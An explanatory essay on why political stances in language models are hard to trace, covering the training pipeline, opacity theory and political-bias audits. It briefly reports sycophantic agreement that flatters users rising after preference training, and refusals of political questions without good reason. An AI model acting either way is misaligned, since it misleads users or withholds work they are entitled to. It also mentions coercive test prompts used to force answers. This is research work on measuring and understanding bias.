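# The black box problem in tracing how language models come to make ideological statements

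## How a language model comes to make a political or moral statement

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by calculating how probable each possible next piece is, selecting one, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about immigration, abortion and the conduct of governments, and some of the answers favour a side. The "black box problem" is the difficulty of explaining why a model gives such an answer. Anyone can read the question and the answer, but the causes that connect them lie in a huge body of training text, several rounds of training, instructions that the user may never see, and billions of numbers set automatically during training.

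### What counts as ideological content

Ideology has many definitions, and *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) adopts one that describes it as a set of beliefs about the right order of society and how to reach it. Explaining a particular answer requires something easier to identify, such as its ideological content. This is text that takes or favours a position on a contested political or moral question, even if it states no opinion. News outlets covering the same event can emphasise different values, priorities and causal explanations, which *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) calls ideological framing. An answer on immigration that opens with labour shortages and one that opens with the price of housing may list the same facts but favour opposite positions. Two answers that quote different think tanks may also differ in this way.

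A chatbot can also favour a side by refusing a request. If it writes an essay for open borders but declines to write one for closed borders, the two responses together favour a side, although the refusal on its own takes no position. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out the company's working definition of bias, which has five types, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Only one is the open declaration that most people would look for, in which the model expresses political opinions as its own. The other four are dismissing the user's viewpoint, reinforcing the user's stance, covering one side more favourably, and refusing political questions without good reason.

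*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separates value-laden questions, which call for a normative judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"), from questions that call only for facts ("What is the current immigration rate?"). A stance is the position that one answer takes on one value-laden question: support, neutral or oppose. A stance needs a stated object, because an answer such as "Yes, we should stop all immigration" agrees with the question but opposes immigration. *Value Drifts* labels answers by topic, so it would count this answer as opposition, whereas labelling by agreement with the question would count it as support.

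The two kinds of question are less distinct than their labels suggest. Answering a question about the immigration rate requires choosing gross or net figures, legal entries or all entries, and a time period. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with documents: a text about a country's tax system may pass as plain information, but a slight turn towards the system's inefficiencies makes it political. This is one reason to be careful with the word "bias". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the word because it implies a distance from neutrality, and nobody has a good definition of neutrality.

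### Tokens, parameters and activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. The network then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The results each layer computes are called activations. They form a list of numbers for each token and differ from passage to passage. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary. None of the parameters or activations is labeled with a topic such as "immigration".

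### One answer, from web page to reply

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, is one of the few developers that publish enough for an outsider to follow an answer from beginning to end. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data and code. Suppose that a user asks a chatbot built on Olmo 3 "Should we stop immigration?" and gets a paragraph that mostly defends immigration.

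That history begins with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took 252.6 billion documents from it, then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages without English text. Removing duplicates brought the total down to 9.7 billion. The language rule excludes the immigration debate in Spanish, Arabic or Turkish unless somebody also wrote about it in English.

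An automatic classifier then gave each remaining page a quality score. Its examples of good text came from instruction and chatbot datasets and from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, so the score measures how closely a page resembles that sort of writing. A calm explainer on asylum law probably scores higher than an angry pamphlet on the same law. If one side of the debate writes more of the pamphlets, the filter shifts the training data towards the other side, even if nobody considered politics when designing it. One sampling curve that Ettinger and colleagues show drops the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages and includes the top 5 per cent seven times.

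The team also sorted the pages into 24 topics, including "Politics". To set each topic's share, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average performance on benchmark tasks. They did not optimise for political balance. The chosen mixture greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software. Ceron and colleagues later sampled about 474,000 documents from the finished mix, excluding code and mathematics, and their classifier labelled 3.84 per cent as left and 2.17 per cent as right.

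Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, turns this text into parameters. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the developers adjust the parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of each token that came next in the text, given the tokens before it. The formula has no term for who wrote the text, where it appeared or whether it was true. Each batch of text slightly adjusts the parameters, and the adjustments from a newspaper editorial and a forum quarrel add up in the same numbers. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, so it could not store all of the text even if the objective rewarded doing so. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, and they can write citations, but they predict citations the same way as any other text. *Large AI models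 are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a market price, a useful summary from which nobody can recover the particulars that went into it.

A language model can pick up a political lean during pretraining simply because one view appears more often in its training text. If most English pages that discuss immigration at length defend it, the model becomes more likely to continue a passage on the subject with a defence. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) suggested early on that models trained on web text might be more socially liberal than models trained on older books because the web is more liberal. This was a hypothesis to explain a difference the study had observed between models, and the study did not isolate the cause.

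Before pretraining ends, Olmo 3 goes through a shorter phase called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. Other models generated some of this text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions. The mix also contains example instructions with answers. Pretraining produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Because of the midtraining data, Olmo 3's base model is only roughly a record of what people wrote on the web. When given a question about whether to stop immigration, a base model may answer it or add more survey questions, since both often follow such a question in text.

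Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts x with model answers y and minimise −log p_θ(y | x), the pretraining objective applied to the answer alone. The people who assemble the examples now influence the model, as do the writers of the answers, which are often other models. Bhatia and colleagues trained one base model, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, on two public datasets. After training on WildChat, aollection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, it rose by 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. They attribute the difference to GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat answers and tended to refuse or reply neutrally. One company's model may therefore have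 acquired a tendency towards neutrality from another company's model through the training examples.

Olmo 3's SFT set takes 302,406 of its 2.1 million examples from WildChat, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the recipe. Political text is rarer in the SFT set than in the pretraining mix and much more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues classed 2.27 per cent of their SFT sample as left-leaning and 0.36 per cent as right-leaning.

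Preference optimization comes next. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), and train the model to favour the first. In the older procedure, human raters' choices train a separate reward model, which then scores the assistant's answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Olmo 3 uses, skips the reward model and minimises

−log σ( β log [p_θ(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [p_θ(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x)] )

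Here p_ref is the model before this stage, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β scales the comparison with that earlier model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to their starting probabilities. What the model learns from a pair depends on how the two answers differ. If both defend immigration and one is merely tidier, the pair carries little information about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data consists mostly of such pairs.

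A model can also learn differences between the preferred and rejected answers that nobody intended to teach it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined Olmo 3's preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, a large model from the Qwen3 family wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that flatters the user, more than doubled after the DPO stage. Such a model could give different replies to a user who mentions being worried about immigration and a user who mentions being an immigrant.

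Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule. Such a rule can check a sum but not an opinion on border policy, so this stage seems less likely to introduce a political lean. Commercial developers may train for political conduct directly. Anthropic writes in an update on its election safeguards that it rewards Claude during training for responses that reflect chosen values and traits, and that its aims include treating political viewpoints equally. Zajko, in *Autocompleting inequality*, argues that commercial values count most in such training.

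The parameters are now fixed, but the reply still depends on the text the network receives. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, usually places a system prompt before the user's message. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's system prompt includes instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terminology. Somebody still has to decide whether "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented migrant" is the neutral term. The software may also insert web pages from a search and notes about the user from earlier conversations, so a search engine's ranking, a publisher's editorial line or the user's own past remarks can shape the answer. The network processes all of this text as one sequence of tokens.

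Finally, the software draws the words at random, using the model's probabilities. Suppose the reply has reached "Immigration" and the model gives "brings" a probability of 0.5, "strains" 0.3 and "has" 0.2. The operator sets a temperature T, and the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and about 30% of replies continue with "strains". At T = 0.5 that falls to about 24%, and as T approaches zero, nearly all replies continue with "brings". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a paragraph that begins "Immigration strains" will tend to go on about strain. A single reply is one draw from a distribution, so another user may have received a reply that takes the opposite view.

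### What a trace asks

Scholars disagree about whether a program with this history can hold an ideology or only reproduce one. Farrell and colleagues group language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies as technologies that reorganise what people have written, and hold that such models have no conception of true and false. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) likewise treats a model's political bias as an extension of ideological structures already in human discourse. Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" as shorthand for fairly stable patterns in the positions a model expresses, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes. They add that a model has a set of response patterns that shift with the role, the instructions and the settings, rather than a single underlying position of the kind they estimate for legislators.

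Whether or not a model believes what it writes, one can trace a statement by finding what would have had to be different for the text to come out otherwise. For the reply about immigration, one can ask which training data made a defence of immigration likely, which training stage made it the usual response, and which internal computation produced it on this occasion. The answers may differ. For example, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) might make the defence the default, while its arguments come from web pages the model processed months earlier, and the activations would show neither fact directly. All three questions apply only if the stance came from the model, since a system prompt or a retrieved article can produce the same paragraph from a model that has no such lean.

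## Why the process is hard to trace

A system is opaque when people who want to explain its output cannot access, or cannot understand, what produced it. Lack of access and lack of understanding need different remedies. If a company hides the system prompt behind a reply on immigration, it can fix that lack of access by publishing a page of text. The Allen Institute for AI hides very little about Olmo 3, but a researcher with all of the model's files would still struggle to explain why it defended immigration.

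### Secrecy, skill and scale

*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015), the best-known account of hidden systems, examines search engines, credit scores and banks. It defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and describes three ways in which firms produce it. Real secrecy is a barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy is a legal obligation to keep information confidential. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment by other means, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages. A commercial chatbot's system prompt and training data may be stored on private servers, and confidentiality agreements may bind the people who rated its answers.

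Pasquale thought secrecy mattered more than complexity at technology companies, because a search engine's staff at least work on a closed system, their own copy of the internet. This argument fits language models less well, because their developers also have access to the whole system but cannot identify a political stance simply by inspecting it.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) separated corporate secrecy from two other sources of opacity. One is a lack of technical literacy, since most people who read a chatbot's reply could not read its training code. The other, which affects specialists too, is a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "human-scale reasoning" (Burrell, quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, 2020). The dimensions are the model's parameters, and the smaller Olmo 3 has 7 billion of them. Training adjusts them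 together in whatever direction improves the predictions. A person explaining a view on immigration might mention wages, asylum and housing, but nothing in the training procedure makes the parameters correspond to those topics.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, published a more general definition in 2009, with computer simulations in mind. According to San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Under both definitions, opacity is relative to a person, so the immigration reply is more opaque to the user than to the operator, who can read the system prompt. San Pedro argues that opacity therefore comes in degrees, and that people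 can sometimes reduce it by learning more.

Whether the reply is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. It is opaque if every multiplication counts, because nobody could check them all. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so a person doing one per second would need more than 200 years to check a single token. But if the model defended immigration because of an instruction in the system prompt, that instruction may be all anyone needs to know to explain the reply.

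Creel doubts that checking the steps would help much, even if someone had the time. A person can follow each calculation in a small neural network and still not see why the network gave the right result, or how much each part contributed to it. She divides transparency into three forms and argues that a system can have any one without the others.

| Form of transparency | What one knows | For the reply on immigration |
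|---|---|---|
| Functional | The rule that turns inputs into outputs | The general rule by which the model takes sides on immigration |
| Structural | How the code carries out that rule | How the network's parts work together to produce the stance |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware | The system prompt, retrieved pages, settings and random draws behind this reply |

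Creel notes that functional transparency is ambiguous in machine learning because it can refer to the algorithm that guides the learning or the one that the system learns. Ettinger and colleagues published the training procedure for Olmo 3, but nobody wrote the rule that the trained model follows when it takes a side, so that rule can't be looked up.

Creel's other examples show what each form can miss. Courts in the United States have used software that predicts reoffending from, among other things, prior arrests. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the scores will be skewed too, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal this. Likewise, the training formula for Olmo 3 is the same whichever way the web pages lean. The code itself can also contain errors. Cosmologists who ran one model through two standard software packages discovered coding errors that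 their field had overlooked. A similar error in a script that filters web pages could remove more pages from one side of the immigration debate than from the other, and the published description of the filter would not reveal it.

### How training mixes documents together

In its simplest form, one step of training changes the parameters θ like this:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, θₜ)

Here x₁ to x_B are the texts in the current batch, and ℓ measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how ℓ would respond to a small change in each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient for an editorial on border policy has a nonzero entry for nearly every parameter, because the model uses nearly all of them to predict the editorial's words. It uses the same parameters to predict recipes and football reports. Training on one document therefore slightly changes billions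 of parameters, each of which is also changed by a vast number of other documents.

A developer could in principle log every adjustment, but the log would not give each document a fixed share of the responsibility, because the gradient depends on θₜ, which earlier documents have changed. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter θ defends immigration with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starts at θ = 0, and takes steps of size 1. A text defending immigration raises θ by 1 − σ(θ), and a text opposing it lowers θ by σ(θ). If the defence comes first, θ rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.62, which leaves the model defending immigration 47 per cent of the time. If the order is reversed, the figure is 53 per cent, so the same two texts produce opposite leans. Real training takes much smaller steps, so swapping two texts would hardly matter, but the effect of every text still depends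 on what the model has processed before it.

Repetition in the training data makes tracing harder. If ten thousand pages argue that immigrants fill labour shortages, removing any one of them has almost no effect on the model. Each page looks irrelevant on its own, even if the model would never have learned the argument without the group.

### Overlapping features

The activations are no easier to read than the parameters. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, use "feature" for a property of the text that the network represents, such as the topic of immigration or a tone of disapproval. Features may overlap within a layer, which lets the layer represent more features than it has numbers. This overlap is called superposition.

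Suppose that a layer computes only two numbers, or activations, per token but has to represent three features: immigration, wages and disapproval. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with (1, 0) for immigration, (−0.5, 0.87) for wages and (−0.5, −0.87) for disapproval. Later layers read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results, and treating a negative total as zero. For a text about wages alone, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), so the reading for wages is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which count as zero. Three features can therefore fit into two numbers, provided that they seldom occur together. If a text disapproves of wages, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and both features register at half strength.

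An investigator who looks only at the first number can't tell a text about wages from a disapproving text, because both give −0.5. Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, and a stance on immigration may be spread over many of them, along with features unrelated to politics. Changing the activations to remove the stance may also change some of those features.

### The experiment that few can run

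The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to retrain the model without it. For example, researchers who suspect think-tank pages that defend immigration could remove those pages, keep everything else the same, and ask the new model the same question about immigration many times. A large drop in the share of replies defending immigration would show that the pages had made a difference. Almost no one can afford to do this with a large model.

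One extra run would often not be enough, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data can differ. To tell the effect of the pages from chance, the investigator needs several runs with the pages and several without. One group of documents can also make up for the absence of another. If either the think-tank pages or the newspaper pages would have been enough to teach the defence, the investigator will see an effect only after removing both. With 20 groups of documents, there are more than a million combinations to leave out.

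Some questions take less computing power to test. Bhatia and colleagues could compare two fine-tuning datasets because each run started from a small base model that was already trained. For questions about pretraining, researchers can train small models from scratch, but they must assume that removing the same pages would have affected the large model in the same way.

### The same behaviour from different causes

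An investigator who cannot retrain the model or examine its network has only its answers to work from, and several different training histories could have produced the same answers. A model's defence of immigration may come from one-sided web pages, from whoever wrote the fine-tuning examples, or from the preferences of raters, and the wording could be the same in each case.

Even a large, careful audit runs into this problem. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 70 statements from a political questionnaire. For each statement, the models had to choose one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model answered every statement ten times under an ordinary system prompt and ten times under each of 12 prompts describing an ideological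 persona, for a total of 63,700 answers. The personas were economically left or right, or socially authoritarian or libertarian, each at three strengths.

The system prompt accounted for about 88 per cent of the variation on the economic axis and 93 per cent on the social one, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 per cent on either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt's share is high partly because they designed the personas to span the ideological range. They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questionnaire, and attributed over 90 per cent of the variation to the model. Both results can be right, because a factor's share depends on how much the investigator varies it, so the model's small share in the first study doesn't show that training hardly matters. A lean that all seven models share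 also doesn't count as variation between them, and under the ordinary prompt all seven came out on the progressive side of the social axis.

The models also changed their answers to largely the same statements, although seven different companies had built them. Bućan and colleagues calculated how far each model shifted on each statement under the most extreme personas, then compared the models in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.79 for the authoritarian persona and 0.81 for the economically right-wing one, where chance would rarely give more than about 0.05. The companies may have trained their models on much the same web text, their raters may have followed similar conventions, or some of the models may have learned from the outputs of others. Perhaps all the models are simply good at following instructions, and an authoritarian persona implies the same answers for every model.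 Bućan and colleagues list these explanations and state that their design cannot distinguish between them.

In the same study, five of the seven models moved less far left on the economic axis under the most radical left-wing persona than under the one a step milder. Earlier research had found that models encode political ideology along roughly straight directions in their activations. If so, pushing a model beyond the range it learned in training should stop working. The result fits that account, but it would also fit safety training that resists extreme prompts, an oddity in the prompt, or a ceiling in the questionnaire. The paper does not present any of its evidence as diagnostic of a mechanism, and leaves the pattern for others to explain by looking inside models.

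Sometimes an apparent effect needs no hidden cause. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by an average of 52 points on the questionnaire's scales, while its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. Training need not have made the models easier to move right, because six of the seven started left of centre on economics and so had further to go in that direction. The left-wing persona brought the models closer to its target than the right-wing persona did to its own.

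Behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. If a model only mirrored its instructions, its answers should have moved further each time the instructions got stronger, so the reversal on the left is evidence that flattery is not the full explanation. Tests can also identify causes in the input, because an investigator can change the system prompt and compare the answers. But each model's training was the same for all 9,100 of its answers, and a test cannot isolate the effect of something that never varies.

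To test whether a factor in training has an effect, researchers need to compare models that differ only in that factor, but models from seven companies differ in many ways at once.

### What publication would cure

If a chatbot company published everything, much of the opacity would disappear. Anyone could read the system prompt and see which retrieved pages went into a reply. Researchers could search the training data, compare checkpoints, and read the instructions given to raters. Ceron and colleagues could count left-leaning and right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's data only because the Allen Institute had released the data.

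Their count does not explain any particular answer, and more files would not change that. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency, questions the common assumption that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works. Pasquale similarly calls transparency "an interim step on the road to intelligibility". Full publication would not remove shared parameters, superposition or the cost of retraining, although outsiders with enough money could then attempt to retrain the model.

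Published training data can also include text generated by models whose own training data is not public. If a researcher traces a stance to answers in Olmo 3's training data that came from GPT-3.5 or Qwen3, the researcher cannot check what in those models' training data led to the answers. Some causes may never have been recorded. For example, a rater who preferred one answer on immigration to another may not have written down the reason.

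Philosophers disagree about what to do with the opacity that remains. Humphreys argued in 2004 that where nobody can eliminate it, computational scientists must stop insisting on transparency and instead improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that scientists and the public need explanations as well as a record of success, and that transparency helps people find unexpected faults. Trial and error would mean adjusting a political chatbot until it passed a test of even-handedness. The developer would then know how it handled the questions on the test, but would know much less about how it would handle questions nobody had thought to include.

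Creel instead proposes seeking the form of transparency that suits the purpose. A user who complains about one slanted reply may need to see only the system prompt and the retrieved pages, while a researcher who wants to know why a model leans the same way across thousands of conversations needs much more.

### The comparison with human opinions

Human thinking is also hard to trace. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, even when we can track their inputs and outputs, and that thinkers recognised such opacity in psychological and social life long ago. A newspaper columnist who defends immigration cannot list everything that led her to that view, so readers weigh her reasons and compare them with what she later writes and does. It is not obvious that they should ask for more from a chatbot.

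Courts rely on reasons more formally. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) explains that in the common law only the legal basis of a decision binds lower courts. Appeal courts look for errors in the stated reasons, without having to examine the judge's brain, and a judge's failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal.

I think the objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of every calculation before trusting any answer.

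A chatbot's stated reasons carry less weight than a columnist's, partly because a columnist is one person who can be held to hers next month. A chatbot may argue the opposite just as fluently the next time it is asked the same question. A new system prompt can change its positions on a larger scale. Bućan and colleagues scored seven models on a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), and the average fell from about 56 to about 6 under the strongest authoritarian persona.

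Researchers can partly make up for this by copying, rerunning and altering models. Nobody can return the columnist to the time before she read a particular article, or ask her the same question ten times without her remembering the earlier times. Bućan and colleagues repeated every statement for every persona, with no memory carried over between runs. With an open-weight model, researchers can also change the activations while it writes, or train two copies on different examples and compare their answers.

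How much tracing is possible depends on who holds the model. Customers of a commercial service can change their prompts, but they cannot alter the network or keep a copy of it. Bućan and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of two days in May 2026, because companies keep changing the models behind their services. Someone who repeats a prompt a month later to investigate a troubling answer may be testing a different model.

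## Establishing what the model says before explaining it

A trace starts from a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "this model favours immigration". If the claim is an artefact of the test, there is nothing to explain, but an investigator will probably still find what looks like a source, because a web-sized training set contains pages on every side of the immigration debate.

A model's habit of agreeing with statements can easily look like a political leaning. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) used statements from voting advice applications, online questionnaires that show European voters which parties are closest to their views. Left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements, while right-wing parties tended to disagree, so a program that always answered "agree" would look left-leaning regardless of their content. They therefore analysed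 agreeing and disagreeing answers separately. The models still matched left-wing parties best in both groups, so a habit of agreeing could not be the full explanation.

### Forced choices and open answers

Many early tests used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given it to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to choose an answer.

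Röttger and colleagues then presented the propositions and the four options to ten models without forcing them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked none about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, 63 per cent argued both sides. Forcing a choice turns these answers into support or opposition. The results also depended on how the prompt forced a choice. The most extreme wording included a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt included threats.

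The team also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write freely, for example in a blog post. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the open one. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model switched the other way. This one-way pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format produced some of the agreement. The open prompts still required a clear stance, so an ordinary user might have received different answers from those in either version.

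These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the questionnaire because it takes few resources to run. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million answers to it from seven open-weight models for *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, and explained that open answers would have been impractical at that scale. They wanted to measure how far descriptions of different personas move the answers, and a fixed format suits that comparison. The answers are much weaker evidence of what the same models would write for someone who asked about immigration in their own words.

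### Wording, sampling and language

Small changes in wording can greatly change the political position a model expresses. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than say how it "perceives" a proposition, its position on the Political Compass moved left from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and in the libertarian direction from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. That move was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the compass website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so the direction of its lean was more stable than the size.

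Negated statements can reveal a model's habit of agreeing, but paraphrases cannot, because a model with that habit will agree with every paraphrase. Ceron and colleagues compared models with six students using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 1 for identical answers, about 0 for unrelated ones and negative when answers tend to reverse. Between a statement and its paraphrase, the students scored 0.90 and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.89, so on this test alone the model would have seemed about as consistent as a person. Between a statement and its negation, where answers ought to reverse, the students scored −0.69 and the model only −0.36.

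The way answers are sampled also affects the results. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes results repeatable but hides a split as close as 51 per cent "agree" to 49 per cent "disagree". Drawing several answers at a higher temperature reveals the split, but a small sample measures it imprecisely. If a model agrees 60 per cent of the time, 30 draws could easily give any figure from about 42 to 78 per cent. Ceron and colleagues required a 95 per cent confidence interval that contained neither 45 nor 55 per cent, which in practice takes about 22 matching answers out of 30.

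The language of the test can also change the result. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study by Luca Rettenberger and colleagues, who gave five open models statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting advice tool. The models sided more with left-wing parties in both languages tested, but their answers were generally more partisan in German than in English. The larger models were more consistent across the two languages. An English test is therefore poor evidence of how a model, particularly a small one, replies to users in German.

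### From 2,160 answers to one score

In their later study of training data, Ceron and colleagues combined many of these checks in one measurement. They started from ProbVAA, the dataset from the 2024 work, which has 239 policy statements from seven European countries. Each statement comes in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a version that reverses the meaning without the word "not". The team combined each version with 12 prompt instructions, making 72 prompts per statement, and drew 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, or 516,240 per model.

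If A is the number of answers that agree and D the number that disagree, the stance on a statement is

S = (A − D) / (A + D)

The score S ranges from −1 for a model that always disagrees to 1 for a model that always agrees. A model that agrees in 1,620 answers and disagrees in 540 has S = (1,620 − 540) / 2,160 = 0.5.

For A and D to measure support, a "disagree" in reply to a negated statement has to count as agreement with the original. Anyone who repeats the procedure should say how they recoded these replies, because recoding changes the result considerably. A model that steadily supports a policy scores 1 with recoding but only 0.33 without it, because it agrees with four versions of the statement and disagrees with the two negated ones. Recoding doesn't fully remove the effect of yes-saying. A model that agreed with all six versions would still score 0.33, because only two of them are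 negated.

The formula leaves out refusals and neutral answers. A model that agreed ten times and declined to take a side 2,150 times would score a perfect 1, so the share of usable answers should be reported with the score. The number of answers can also make the result look more precise than it is. If the wording of each prompt fully determines the answer, all 30 draws for that prompt are identical, and the 2,160 answers contain no more information than 72.

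The next step combines statements into a position on a broader policy, such as restrictive migration. Let rⱼ be the model's S for statement j. Human annotators have already set aⱼ to +1 if agreeing with the statement favours the policy and −1 if it opposes the policy. The policy score is

Σⱼ |rⱼ| (aⱼ rⱼ) / Σⱼ |rⱼ|

The weighted score is an average in which each statement's weight is the strength of the model's answer. Suppose a policy has two statements, both coded +1, and the model scores 0.5 on the first and −0.1 on the second. The weighted score is (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4. The plain mean is 0.2. The weighting doubles the apparent support because it gives the weak second answer only one-fifth the weight of the first.

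That choice matters most for base models, which often answer inconsistently. In 2024 the team left base models out because none gave reliable answers. The weighted score lets researchers include them, and all the base models in the later study had rather weak scores. But the weighted score can make a few consistent answers look like a position on a whole policy. If a base model scores −0.05 on nine statements and 0.6 on a tenth, all coded +1, the plain mean is 0.015, which is almost no lean, while the weighted score is 0.32. An investigator should see the ten separate results before looking in the pretraining data for the cause of such a score.

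### The companies' tests and a newspaper's

Developers have moved towards evaluating open-ended answers. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A milder conservative question was "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 to 1 for the company's five types of bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. The models were least objective on strongly charged liberal questions. OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero, so a low positive score is not in itself evidence of a political lean.

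The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of the political ones could be biased. The overall score also does not show which way the bias leans, so an investigator cannot use it to decide which side's material to look for.

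Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, compares answers to opposite requests, such as one to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. On a separate measure, Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46 per cent of answers.

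The Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. Each score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a difference between two scores does not necessarily come from training.

In June 2026 the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots. According to AInauten, a news site that summarised the article under the same title, the Post used the programming interfaces rather than the apps and limited answers to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90 per cent. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only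 left-leaning arguments in 43 per cent of its answers and both sides in 57 per cent. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

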